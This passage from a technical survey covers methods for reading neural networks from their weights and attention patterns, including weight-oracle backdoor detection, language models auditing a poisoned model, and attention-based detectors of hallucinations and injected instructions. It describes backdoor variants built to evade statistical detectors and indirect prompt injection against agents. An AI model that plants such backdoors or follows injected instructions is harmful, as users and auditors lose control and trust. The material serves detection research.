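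Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data is too varied, but they hope that language models contain short sub-programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Their method recovered this mechanism automatically from a model trained to copy text. Size would also be a problem, because a single token-by-token table for Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have over 16 billion entries if written out in full, twice as many as the model has weights.

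Other researchers make decompilation easier by changing the transformer, which an auditor who receives a finished model can't do. Huang and colleagues cite several projects from 2023 to 2026 that train variants with discrete attention or discrete internal values. These variants convert more directly into code.

### Flow charts as labels

iter.ca's flow-chart proposal, in which an interpreter recovers the chart that a model has learned to follow, is an attempt to extend the Tracr work to ordinary weights. A chart might tell a model to ask for an order number if a customer mentions a refund, and to apologise first if the customer also sounds angry. Unlike a RASP program, a chart specifies only what the model should do, so the model is free to find its own way of doing it. The interpreter would therefore learn from realistic weights, but its answer wouldn't explain the mechanism.

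Like Baker's natural models, an experiment by Atkinson is a step in this direction. Atkinson trained tiny recurrent networks, with about 5,000 weights each, to follow one of two rules. One rule accepts any string of a's, and the other accepts only strings with an even number of a's. Each rule amounts to a very small flow chart. An interpreter with 3 million weights learned to tell from a network's weights which rule it followed, but it needed more than 100,000 networks to do this well, and recovering a real flow chart would mean choosing among far more than two possibilities.

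A second experiment by Atkinson suggests how well an interpreter might handle combinations. He retrained the last 400,000 weights of one image model 60,000 times, each time to recognise a randomly chosen kind of object. After training on copies with their neurons reordered, the interpreter picked the right kind from 1,000 possibilities 71.3% of the time. But when a model had learned two kinds of object, the interpreter's top two guesses were both right only 1.4% of the time. The interpreter also did much better than chance on models that Atkinson had broken by shuffling their neurons, so it was relying partly on statistics of the weights, not only on what the network computes.

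Hidden behaviours may be even harder to recover. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* trained small networks to recognise 16 secret strings of 64 bits, using near-misses as negative examples. For three-layer networks, a transformer that read the weights recovered an average of 1.82 of the 16 strings in its top 16 guesses. Searching for inputs that the network accepts did worse, finding almost none.

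Fine-tuning one base model on many flow charts would take less compute than training each model from scratch, and the models would share most of their internal representations. But the interpreter would then be reading a weight diff, and its labels would not describe what the base model already did. Kabra and colleagues instead label whole networks with each network's own outputs, which are available for any network.

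## Weight Oracles: reading every parameter of a small transformer

Accuracy is the simplest thing to predict from a whole network's weights. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, using a wide range of training settings. For each layer, they took the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights, and did the same for the biases, which gave 56 numbers per network. On one of their four image datasets, a predictor built from decision trees explained 98.4% of the variation in test accuracy from these numbers, slightly more than the 97.0% it explained from the full list of weights. Many of the networks had learned nothing, and this was probably easy to detect from their weights. Describing a network's behaviour is much harder. Two networks that recognise completely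 different objects can both be right half the time, so a predictor can get both accuracies right without any information about which objects each network recognises.

In October 2026, Kabra and colleagues tried to get answers in words from raw weights. Their interpreter, called a weight oracle, has no base model to compare the subject model with, unlike a LoRAcle or a DIT adapter. They first taught a language model to calculate with another network's weights, then trained one to answer questions about defects.

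### One token per row

The subject models have the same dimensions as the small example layer from the beginning, with vectors of 8 numbers. Each model learns to sort its input into ten classes, using a random assignment of 1,000 tokens to classes. The interpreter is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion weights.

1. The software cuts each weight matrix into rows of 8 or 16 numbers.
2. A learned linear layer converts each row to 2,048 numbers, the width of the interpreter's own token vectors.
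3. The software adds a learned label for the matrix the row came from, such as the query matrix.
4. The interpreter receives all these tokens together with a question.

The four attention matrices have 8 rows each, the two feed-forward matrices have 16 and 8, and the final classifier has 10, which gives 66 tokens, one per row. Kabra and colleagues say a subject model has about 2,000 weights, although matrices with these dimensions contain only 592.

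Neither figure includes the embedding table, which the oracle doesn't receive. The table has 8 numbers for each of 1,000 tokens, which makes it larger than the rest of the model. Each backdoor trigger in the tests is a single token, and only the embedding table links tokens to directions inside the model. So the oracle might detect that a trigger exists, but it can't identify which token it is.

### Learning to multiply

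Most of a transformer's computation consists of dot products. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, −1) is 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means taking the dot product of each row with the vector. In the first exercise, Kabra and colleagues gave the interpreter ten random rows and one random vector, and asked which row had the largest dot product with the vector.

For about 2,000 training steps, the interpreter was right 10% of the time, which is chance. Around step 2,200, after about 280,000 examples, its accuracy jumped to about 92%. Researchers call such a sudden improvement grokking. Kabra and colleagues adopt an explanation from earlier work, in which a general method forms slowly alongside a shortcut and eventually replaces it because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

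The jump never came without the labels from step 3, because the interpreter couldn't tell which tokens were weights and which were the vector. It also never came when the learning rate was three times lower. Someone who stopped a run after 1,500 steps, or chose a slightly cautious learning rate, could have wrongly concluded that a language model can't do this.

The next exercise was to simulate a whole feed-forward block in one pass. For an incoming vector h, the block computes

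h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h)

where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices and GELU is the nonlinear function between them. Accuracy stopped at 45% and stayed there. The cause was the h at the start of the formula. Because the block adds its result to h, the output resembles the input, and a classifier that looks only at h is right 45.1% of the time. The interpreter had found this shortcut and was ignoring the matrices. The soft prompt of Swadha and colleagues failed in a similar way, since the text beside it offered an easier route to the answer. In both cases, training gave the interpreter no strong reason to use the weights.

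Kabra and colleagues solved the problem by dividing up the computation. One simulated run of the subject model now takes five passes of the interpreter, each multiplying one weight matrix by a vector. Between passes, ordinary code applies the normalisation and nonlinear function, adds the biases, multiplies by the attention output matrix, and carries the results forward. They trained the interpreter on random matrices first and real transformers last. Before the real transformers, it already scored 88 to 93% on models it had never seen, and it finished at 99.0%.

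Ordinary code could do the whole calculation exactly, so the interpreter has no practical use as a simulator, even at 99%. The 99% result shows that a language model can learn to use weights given as tokens. The 45% plateau matters more for interpretation, because the interpreter could not learn to chain even two matrix multiplications in a single pass. A reader would have to follow many such steps to describe what a network does from its weights alone.

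### Training on harmless defects

For the second phase, Kabra and colleagues trained an interpreter to diagnose subject models, without having to predict their outputs. The training models came in ten kinds, one of which was an ordinary undamaged network. The others had harmless defects that the researchers put there on purpose:

- enlarged or distorted attention matrices (three kinds);
- a shortcut, in which one token or position pushes the answer towards one class (two kinds);
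- dead neurons, added noise, no training at all, or a lopsided final classifier.

The software kept a pool of 60 models and replaced some of them every 100 steps, so the oracle trained on about 4,400 models in total. It learned to answer 17 fixed questions with short answers, such as "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?" Most concern the size of some matrices or how strongly one direction dominates. None is about backdoors, and none of the models it trained on had one.

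In the "dominant token" models, though, a particular token anywhere in the input pushes the answer towards a particular class. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that this defect is the closest thing to a backdoor in the training data. Their result therefore shows transfer from one kind of token shortcut to another, a smaller step than the phrase "trained only on benign pathologies" suggests.

Weight Oracles tests a model by asking the oracle 13 questions, scoring each answer as positive if suspicious and negative if normal, and combining the scores. In the paper's examples, a clean model scored −55.5 and a model with an obvious backdoor scored +93.5. The hardest backdoored model to detect, whose backdoor had barely changed the weights, scored −56.5, slightly less suspicious than the clean model.

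### Four kinds of backdoor

The main test set had 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, with four kinds of attack:

- **Standard:** attention carries the trigger's signal from the start of the input to the end.
- **Adaptive:** the attacker also trains the model to look normal to simple statistical detectors.
- **Late trigger:** the signal mostly avoids the attention pathway.
- **Faint:** the attacker accepts a less reliable backdoor that changes the weights less.

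The table compares the oracle with two detectors that need no training. One measures the total size of the weights. The other tests for large value and output matrices in the attention half of the layer and for a dominant direction in them. All scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Attack | Total size | Attention detector | Oracle | Oracle started from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
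| Standard | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 | 0.974 |
| Adaptive | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| Late trigger | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 | 0.566 |
| Faint | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 | 0.496 |

The attention detector beat the oracle on the standard attack, which leaves the signature that the detector detects. On late triggers and faint backdoors, the detector was no better than guessing, while the oracle stayed above 0.74. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect would prefer the oracle.

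These scores are imprecise because, if the four attacks were equally common, each row is based on only about a dozen backdoored models. In a separate test with only standard attacks, the oracle averaged 0.93 over five runs and the best attention detector scored 0.752, which reverses their order in the first row. None of the four attackers trained against the oracle, so its score on the adaptive attack doesn't show that it would work against an attacker who did.

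The oracle in the last column started with the input layers and matrix labels from the simulation phase. Its overall AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the oracle trained from scratch. The simulator had learned to multiply rows by vectors, but the questions are about the sizes and patterns of weights and require no multiplication. Simulation training helped with questions about the attention pathway, which may be why the oracle did so well on standard attacks. It hurt on questions about how a model differs from a normally trained one, since the simulation phase used only normally trained models. Kabra and colleagues still see simulation as the right starting point for detecting cryptographic backdoors.

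When the oracle catches 94% of standard backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean models. If backdoors are rare, most of the models it flags would be clean.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. A simple classifier can detect the backdoors with an AUROC of 0.88 in the interpreter's first 11 layers, before the interpreter has done much with the question, compared with 0.93 in the last layers. Kabra and colleagues say that the early layers do something similar to the statistical detectors, but they didn't test whether a much smaller network trained on the same defects would do as well. A weight oracle of this kind is a flexible anomaly detector with a fixed list of questions, and it can't yet describe what a network has learned.

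### General language models as weight readers

In early November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI, could read, repair and write small networks. It had no training for these tasks and wasn't allowed to use gradient descent. They call this ability weight-space programming. The result made it much less clear which models need special training to read weights.

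*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reviews the eight experiments and separates well-measured results from anecdotes. In the table, "text only" means that Astra had to answer in a single reply without running code.

| Task | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a 17,253-weight network plays | Text only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | Text only | 3 of 3 |
| Name the training language of a small text model without its first and last layers | Python | 6 of 6 attempts, on 3 models |
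| Repair a network that drives a car | Text only | Success rose from 0 of 256 to 1,024 of 1,024 episodes |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | Text only | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network |
| Write a 1.5-million-weight network that plays Go | Python, 50 trial runs | Won 81–84% of games against two small trained networks |
| Pick out the flattering model of a pair | Python, weights only | 0 of 4 |
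| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | Python, 50 trial runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The reading results look the most relevant to interpreters, but the sample is tiny and the game networks are unusually easy to read. Each network receives a 10-by-10 grid with five channels, and the prompt describes what each channel contains, such as the player's position or the moving objects. The first layer connects these 500 inputs to 32 units, so it holds 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. Each of those weights belongs to a known square and kind of object. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned them into a heatmap with three lines of Python. The heatmap for Breakout shows the paddle as a horizontal line at the bottom, and most people could name the game from it.

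In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers came from the weights.

Smaller models are less reliable. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers from Qwen for three of the games, each after 46 to 65 minutes of reasoning. Over 132 attempts by Goworek and colleagues, the same model was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights. Qwen does extract some information from the weights, but it is much less reliable than Willison's three successes in a row made it look.

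### Where objects are and what they do

Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment, to test whether Astra could identify more than the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra named this game in all three runs and found the nine holes. But it wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it and avoids the hitting action.

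In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra correctly described a player that moves down past moving hazards to a moving target, but it called the game Frogger all three times and never identified the ship as the source of the hazards. In the last game, the player can't leave the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra worked this out in one of three runs, reasoning that two actions with strong weights must do something if they don't move the player.

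Astra usually missed actions and their effects, which are mostly what an auditor would want to know about. The position of a reward is visible in one layer, but the effect of an action often isn't in the policy network because the game's rules determine it. A reader can at best infer the effect from how the network uses the action.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed more of the hints. He gave Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, without telling it the dataset or the classes. For the classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a very common dataset of vehicles and animals, it named the dataset with 90% confidence. It had found that the last layer's weights split the ten outputs into two groups, which match the vehicles and the animals.

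He then renumbered the outputs, which doesn't affect how well the network works. Opus 5.5 used the weights to find the vehicle group at its new positions, but it named the classes from memory, in the standard CIFAR-10 order. All nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. For example, it read automobile and truck as deer and horse.

The same thing happened with a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus 5.5 correctly found a green feature that favours one output, but it took that output to mean "frog" when it means trees. It was 70% confident that the images show animals and 45% confident in the class names. Most of these tests were single runs, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader in one reply. Still, the tests show that an interpreter can read real structure from weights and attach a false meaning to it. Renumbering the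 outputs is an easy way to detect this, much like rerunning an interpreter with the wrong adapter.

### Edited and written weights

Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B is the best-measured result. The model often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Astra traced the problem to one direction that the feed-forward blocks of two layers write, and subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers to maths problems that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. As Maier points out, the edit removed an obstacle and didn't add mathematical skill. Astra raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely has this problem, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. There was also only one attempt at each budget of trial runs. With 25 trial runs instead of 50, the edited Qwen model scored only 14.1%.

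Astra's own game networks are more like Tracr's compiled transformers than like trained ones. Its Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Six units in the first layer compute where the ball will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate this network back into Python without running it. Both of the resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Decompiling worked because the weights were built from a program, unlike those of a trained network.

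When there is no simple program to write down, the method does much worse. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7% for ordinary training. Written weights are also fragile. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) found that random noise as large as the first step of further training removed most of their success.

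*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a larger test that covers reading, repairing and writing weights. Its 42 tasks use networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. The models being tested can analyse the weights with code, but the benchmark limits or forbids running the networks. Scores range from 0 to 1, and an edit loses points if it damages other abilities.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
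|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repair a network | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognise impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Write a network | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compress a network without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on impossible edits, so neither model could tell a missing ability from a blocked one. The reading scores are high, but they average over very different tasks. Naming the game a small network plays counts as much as using a weight diff to identify the concept a fine-tune taught. Marasini and colleagues don't give separate scores for these tasks, so the high average is weak evidence that the models can read fine-tunes.

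### Looking for a poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues also tried an audit. They gave Astra two language models as text files, each with 190 million weights, and told it that one was poisoned. Astra could open the files but not run any code. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

| Poisoned model | Correct choices by Astra |
|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
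| Poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona, against a harmless one | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, against a harmless one | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

Chance is one half in every row, so only the first and third results are good evidence of skill. Astra never named a trigger or described what the malicious model did.

Astra's perfect score in the first row depended on a side effect. Training had changed the embeddings of a few rarely used special tokens in the poisoned model, while in the clean model they still looked untrained. Like the weight oracle, Astra detected an anomaly but couldn't explain it. It identified these tokens as the trigger, but they had probably changed because the gibberish, which the researchers drew at random from the whole vocabulary, contained them. An attack that produced normal words would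 leave no such trace.

### From 66 tokens to 1.6 million

Kabra and colleagues call scaling the main open problem. With one token per row, the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of weights, because larger models also have longer rows. Qwen3-8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, and each of its 36 layers has 38,912 rows: 4,096 each in the query and output matrices, 1,024 each in the key and value matrices, and 12,288, 12,288 and 4,096 in the three feed-forward matrices.

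| | Small transformer | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 36 |
| Rows per layer | 56 | 38,912 |
| Rows in the final output matrix | 10 | 151,936 |
| Tokens for the interpreter | 66 | 1,552,768 |
| Weights in those tokens | 592 | 7.6 billion |

The number of weights grows by a factor of about 13 million, and the number of tokens by a factor of about 24,000. Including the input embeddings brings the total to 1.7 million tokens, enough to fill 13 contexts of 131,072 tokens each. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the compute for that step grows with the square of the length, by a factor of about 550 million.

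Each token would also have to hold far more. The toy interpreter uses 2,048 numbers to represent a row of 8. A row of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 or 12,288 numbers, so the same interpreter would have to compress it to a half or a sixth of its length. Simulation would also be slower, because following a single text through Qwen3-8B's layers at one pass per matrix would take 252 passes. The errors in each pass would carry over into the next.

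Reading weights as text, as Astra does, is even less efficient. If each weight takes about four text tokens, the 17,253 weights of a game network take about 70,000 tokens, and an 8-billion-weight model would need 32 billion. A model with file access can choose which parts to read, but it reads only a small fraction of the weights. In the audit by Goworek and colleagues, the longest runs of Qwen3.8-27B used about 10 million input tokens on two models with a combined 380 million weights. Even at one token per weight, that would cover less than 3% of the weights.

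Kabra and colleagues suggest compressing the weights first, much as LoRAcles keep only the strongest directions of a fine-tuning change. A full weight matrix usually spreads its content over many more directions than a fine-tuning change does, and nobody has yet tested whether the signs of a backdoor would survive the compression.

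## Attention patterns as input to a trained interpreter

Attention patterns are much easier to collect than labelled networks, because a model produces a new set for every text it processes. Interpreters that answer questions about these patterns in words have been proposed, but nobody seems to have trained one. Several groups have trained classifiers on attention patterns, mostly to detect hallucinations (statements a model makes up) or instructions an attacker has hidden in text a model will read.

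### A pattern for three tokens

In one head of the small example layer, given the tokens "the", "cat" and "sat", the query for "sat" might be (2, 0, 1, 0), and the keys might be (0, 1, 0, 1) for "the", (1, 0, 2, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1, −2, 0) for "sat". The dot products of the query with these keys are 0, 4 and 0. Dividing by 2, the square root of the head's size, gives 0, 2 and 0, whose exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 9.39, gives the attention weights for "sat", which are about 0.1 on "the", 0.8 on "cat" and 0.1 on "sat" itself.

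If the query for "cat" is (0, 2, 1, 0), its dot products with the first two keys are both 2, so "cat" attends equally to those two tokens, with a weight of one half on each. The first token can attend only to itself.

| | from "the" | from "cat" | from "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "sat" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Changing "cat" to "dog" in the text might change the 0.8 to 0.6 without changing any weights. Like an activation oracle, an interpreter of attention patterns would therefore miss a backdoor unless the text contained its trigger.

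### Over a billion entries

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head's attention pattern has 1,000 × 1,000 entries, which makes 1.152 billion across all heads. About half are always zero because no token can attend to a later one, which leaves about 577 million. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this number, and at about 3,700 tokens it equals the number of weights in the model.

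One can calculate the attention patterns from the weights and the activations entering each layer. Those activations come to only 147 million numbers for the same text. An interpreter of patterns would therefore benefit only from having this information in a more convenient form.

The software that runs language models normally avoids storing attention patterns. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) found that keeping them for an input of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a classifier that used activations needed 2.2 gigabytes. Some newer models also replace ordinary attention in many layers with methods that never produce these patterns.

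### A few numbers per head

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, try to detect statements that a document in the prompt doesn't support. They suspected that a model makes more of these when it draws too little on the document and too much on its own answer so far. For each head and each new token, they calculate

lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

where C is the average share per document token and N is the average share per token of the answer so far. Suppose a head draws 90% from a 900-token document and 10% from the 10 tokens already written. Then C is 0.001, N is 0.01, and the ratio is about 0.09.

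Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so the method represents each answer token as 1,024 ratios, one per head, however long the text is. It averages these over a passage and classifies the result with a logistic regression. The ratios don't record which part of the document a head attends to, so summarising the wrong paragraph might produce the same ratios as summarising the right one.

On answers to questions, the ratio-based classifier's AUROC was 0.912, practically the same as the 0.914 for a classifier trained on activations from layer 28. When Chuang and colleagues applied both classifiers to summaries, the scores were 0.853 and 0.836. On arbitrary chunks of eight tokens, the gap was wider (0.661 and 0.577), but neither score is good. The ratio-based classifier was still useful for choosing between drafts. Llama-2-7B wrote eight candidates for each chunk of a news summary, and keeping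 the one the classifier rated best raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives each token a score for each head. The score is the average share of attention the token receives from itself and all later tokens, minus the share it receives from itself. These scores are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. In the three-token example, "cat" receives 0.5 from itself and 0.8 from "sat", an average of 0.65, so its score is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. The scores for "the" and "sat" are −0.47 and 0.

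The method sorts each head's scores and keeps up to 100 of the largest. It then compresses the scores from all heads to 512 numbers and feeds them to a logistic regression. After sorting, the scores can no longer be matched to particular tokens or pairs of tokens. Even so, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was between 0.79 and 0.89 on six question-answering datasets. Using only each token's attention to itself gave 0.77 to 0.84.

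### Keeping the links between tokens

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attention values for individual pairs of tokens. Its method, CHARM, turns a text into a graph in which each token is a node. It links two tokens if the attention between them is above 0.05 in at least one head, and labels the link with the attention values from all heads. A graph neural network then updates each token's vector using the vectors of the linked tokens it attends to, and the last layer predicts whether the token belongs to a hallucination.

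The table shows how the threshold affects the result on questions about documents. AUPR measures how well a method finds the hallucinated tokens while raising few false alarms.

| Smallest share kept | Links per text | Memory | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 197,785 | 1,177 MB | 40.1% |
| 0.05 | 14,884 | 104 MB | 40.3% |
| 0.5 | 1,119 | 23 MB | 38.4% |

Removing over 99% of the possible links lowers performance by only about two points, so most of a pattern seems to be unnecessary for this task, though it may matter for others. A head that attends evenly to 100 tokens gives each a weight of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 removes all of these links. The most important head in the compiled letter counter described earlier attends evenly to all the letters so far, so it would disappear from the graph on a long enough text.

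CHARM's AUROC on these questions was 0.748, against 0.730 for the best activation classifier and 0.719 for lookback ratios. Lookback ratios did much worse here than in their original test, probably because Frasca and colleagues classified single tokens and made sure that no text appeared in both the training and test sets. Attention alone scored 0.704 on gender bias and 0.765 on arithmetic, lower than the 0.766 and 0.781 for activations. Combining the two raised the scores to 0.778 and 0.808, so each seems to add information that the other classifier missed.

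### Detecting injected instructions

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may find instructions there that its user never gave. Attention Tracker, a 2025 detector, measures how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to the user's instruction, as a fraction of its attention to the instruction and the outside text combined. It averages this fraction over a few selected attention heads and treats a low value as a sign of an attack.

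Kawasaki and Lee confirmed that Attention Tracker works on short prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.97 over five models. The average fell to 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read long outputs from software tools. They then trained a linear classifier, AttnDA, that gives every head its own weight. When both methods were trained on AgentDojo examples, AttnDA scored 0.94 and Attention Tracker scored 0.62. In one model, 42% of the heads put a larger fraction of their attention on the user's instruction during these attacks. Attention Tracker is based on the opposite pattern and ignores all such heads. The AgentDojo sample has only 51 examples, so the exact scores are uncertain.

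Kawasaki and Lee also tested each method on datasets it hadn't been trained on. AttnDA averaged 0.79, compared with 0.58 for a classifier trained on activations. They suggest that activations contain more details of particular texts, such as keywords, which a classifier can memorise.

Some instructions in outside text are harmless. For example, a grammar checker may tell a writing assistant to use the active voice, which is what the user wants. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a classifier to distinguish conflicting instructions, helpful instructions and text with no instructions. For each pair of a token in the outside text and a token in the user's instruction, it lists every head's share of attention between them. One version averages these lists and classifies the average. The other puts each list through a small neural network before averaging.

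The order matters because averaging first can hide a few strong links. If a head's shares for two pairs are 0 and 0.4, the average is 0.2, the same as for two pairs with 0.2 each. A network that responds only to shares above 0.3 can distinguish these cases if it is applied before the averaging, but not after. On a benchmark from other researchers, with Qwen3-8B, the version that averages first missed 14% of the instructions that broke the system prompt's rules, while the other version missed 4%. Neither version keeps track of where in the text the instruction was.

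Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, split attacks on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into those that worked and those that the model didn't follow. They compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Detector | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| PIShield, which uses activations | 0.637 | 0.898 |

The scores are AUROCs, and Gemma-4-26B showed the same contrast. A model can detect an injected instruction without following it, but it has to draw information from the instruction to follow it. This is perhaps the best reason for an auditor to look at attention patterns, since they are closer to what affects the answer than evidence that the model detected the instruction.

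### Reading the patterns of an unfamiliar model

A head's function in one model is a poor guide to the function of the head at the same position in another. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but when *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of heads at matching positions for the same hallucinated token, the correlation was only 0.04.

One solution is to match the heads first. Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 1,600 heads of Llama-2-13B to the 1,024 heads of the 7B model, so that a classifier trained on the smaller model could work on the larger one. The transferred classifier's AUROC on summaries was 0.735, compared with 0.840 for a classifier trained on the larger model.

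Like CHARM, LEMON is a graph network. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer, and in its best version, the same small network processes the shares of every head. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also remove the layer numbers so that LEMON can work on models of different depths, even though reordering layers, unlike reordering heads, changes what a model computes. They trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, with each of the six as the test model in turn.

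| Hallucination detector | Average AUROC on the new model |
|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.481 |
| Activations | 0.514 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios with matched heads | 0.571 |
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.598 |
| LEMON with attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON with attention and token probabilities | 0.694 |

LoRAcles and introspection adapters need new training for each base model, so LEMON's ability to transfer to an unfamiliar model is an advantage. But its score of 0.694 is modest, and its design prevents it from learning that a particular head is especially informative, which is what a classifier for a single model mostly relies on. Running LEMON adds only 6 to 8% to the time Llama-2-13B takes to generate text.

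### Where information comes from and what it is

The largest shares in a pattern are often the least informative. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes heads in which most tokens draw heavily on one position, often the first. A common explanation is that the shares must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to draw from somewhere. If the first token counts as part of the document, a lookback ratio can't distinguish such a head from one that is fetching facts.

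An attention pattern also doesn't show what information the head moves. If the value vector for "cat" were all zeros, an attention share of 0.8 on it would contribute nothing. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its own pattern analysis. Two heads with identical patterns could also move different information, such as the fact that "cat" is singular and the fact that it is an animal.

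In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), attention patterns didn't help explain why a model sometimes uses a word right after being told not to. Just before the answer, the average share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently.

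### Does attention explain a prediction?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed that attention shows which words are the reason for a model's prediction. They found that attention shares correlated only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of deleting the word, although those two measures agreed well with each other. They also replaced the attention shares in trained models with very different ones and found that the predictions hardly changed. They argued that if a model attends mostly to "brilliant" when it classifies a film review as positive, but would give the same answer while attending mostly to "and", its attention to "brilliant" can't be a faithful explanation.

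In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence on correlation but objected to the experiment with replaced shares. Jain and Wallace had searched for new shares separately for each text and inserted them by hand, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The average film review has 179 words, so it isn't surprising that many ways of dividing attention among them lead to the same yes-or-no answer. In their view, an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

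Their own tests gave mixed results. On two news datasets, giving every word an equal share of attention worked almost as well as learning the shares, so they couldn't settle the question with these datasets. They also used a trained model's shares to weight the words in a simpler model that couldn't use context. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the simpler model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.753 with these shares and 0.404 with equal ones. When they trained a whole model to make similar predictions with different attention, its shares gave only 0.503. For anaemia, though, the original and alternative shares did equally well.

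*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes attempts to settle the dispute as inconclusive. Later work has partly turned to better measures. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that an attention weight multiplied by its gradient predicts a word's importance better than the weight alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions another method, which accounts for the size of the vectors that the attention head moves.

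The original experiments used small networks with one attention layer, so their results don't transfer directly to a model with 1,152 heads. They also don't undermine the classifiers above, which only require attention to correlate with hallucinations or attacks. They matter more for an interpreter that explains why a model gave an answer. If its training labels were based on the assumption that the input with the largest share of attention is the reason for the answer, it would learn to give the explanations that Jain and Wallace criticised.

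### Reading a head from its parameters

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, study the half of a head that patterns leave out. Their method, MAPS, doesn't run the model or train an interpreter. For each head, it calculates

M = E · W · U

where E is the embedding table, W is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and U is the matrix that converts the model's final vectors into scores for each word. M has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "France" shows which words the head makes more likely when it draws from "France".

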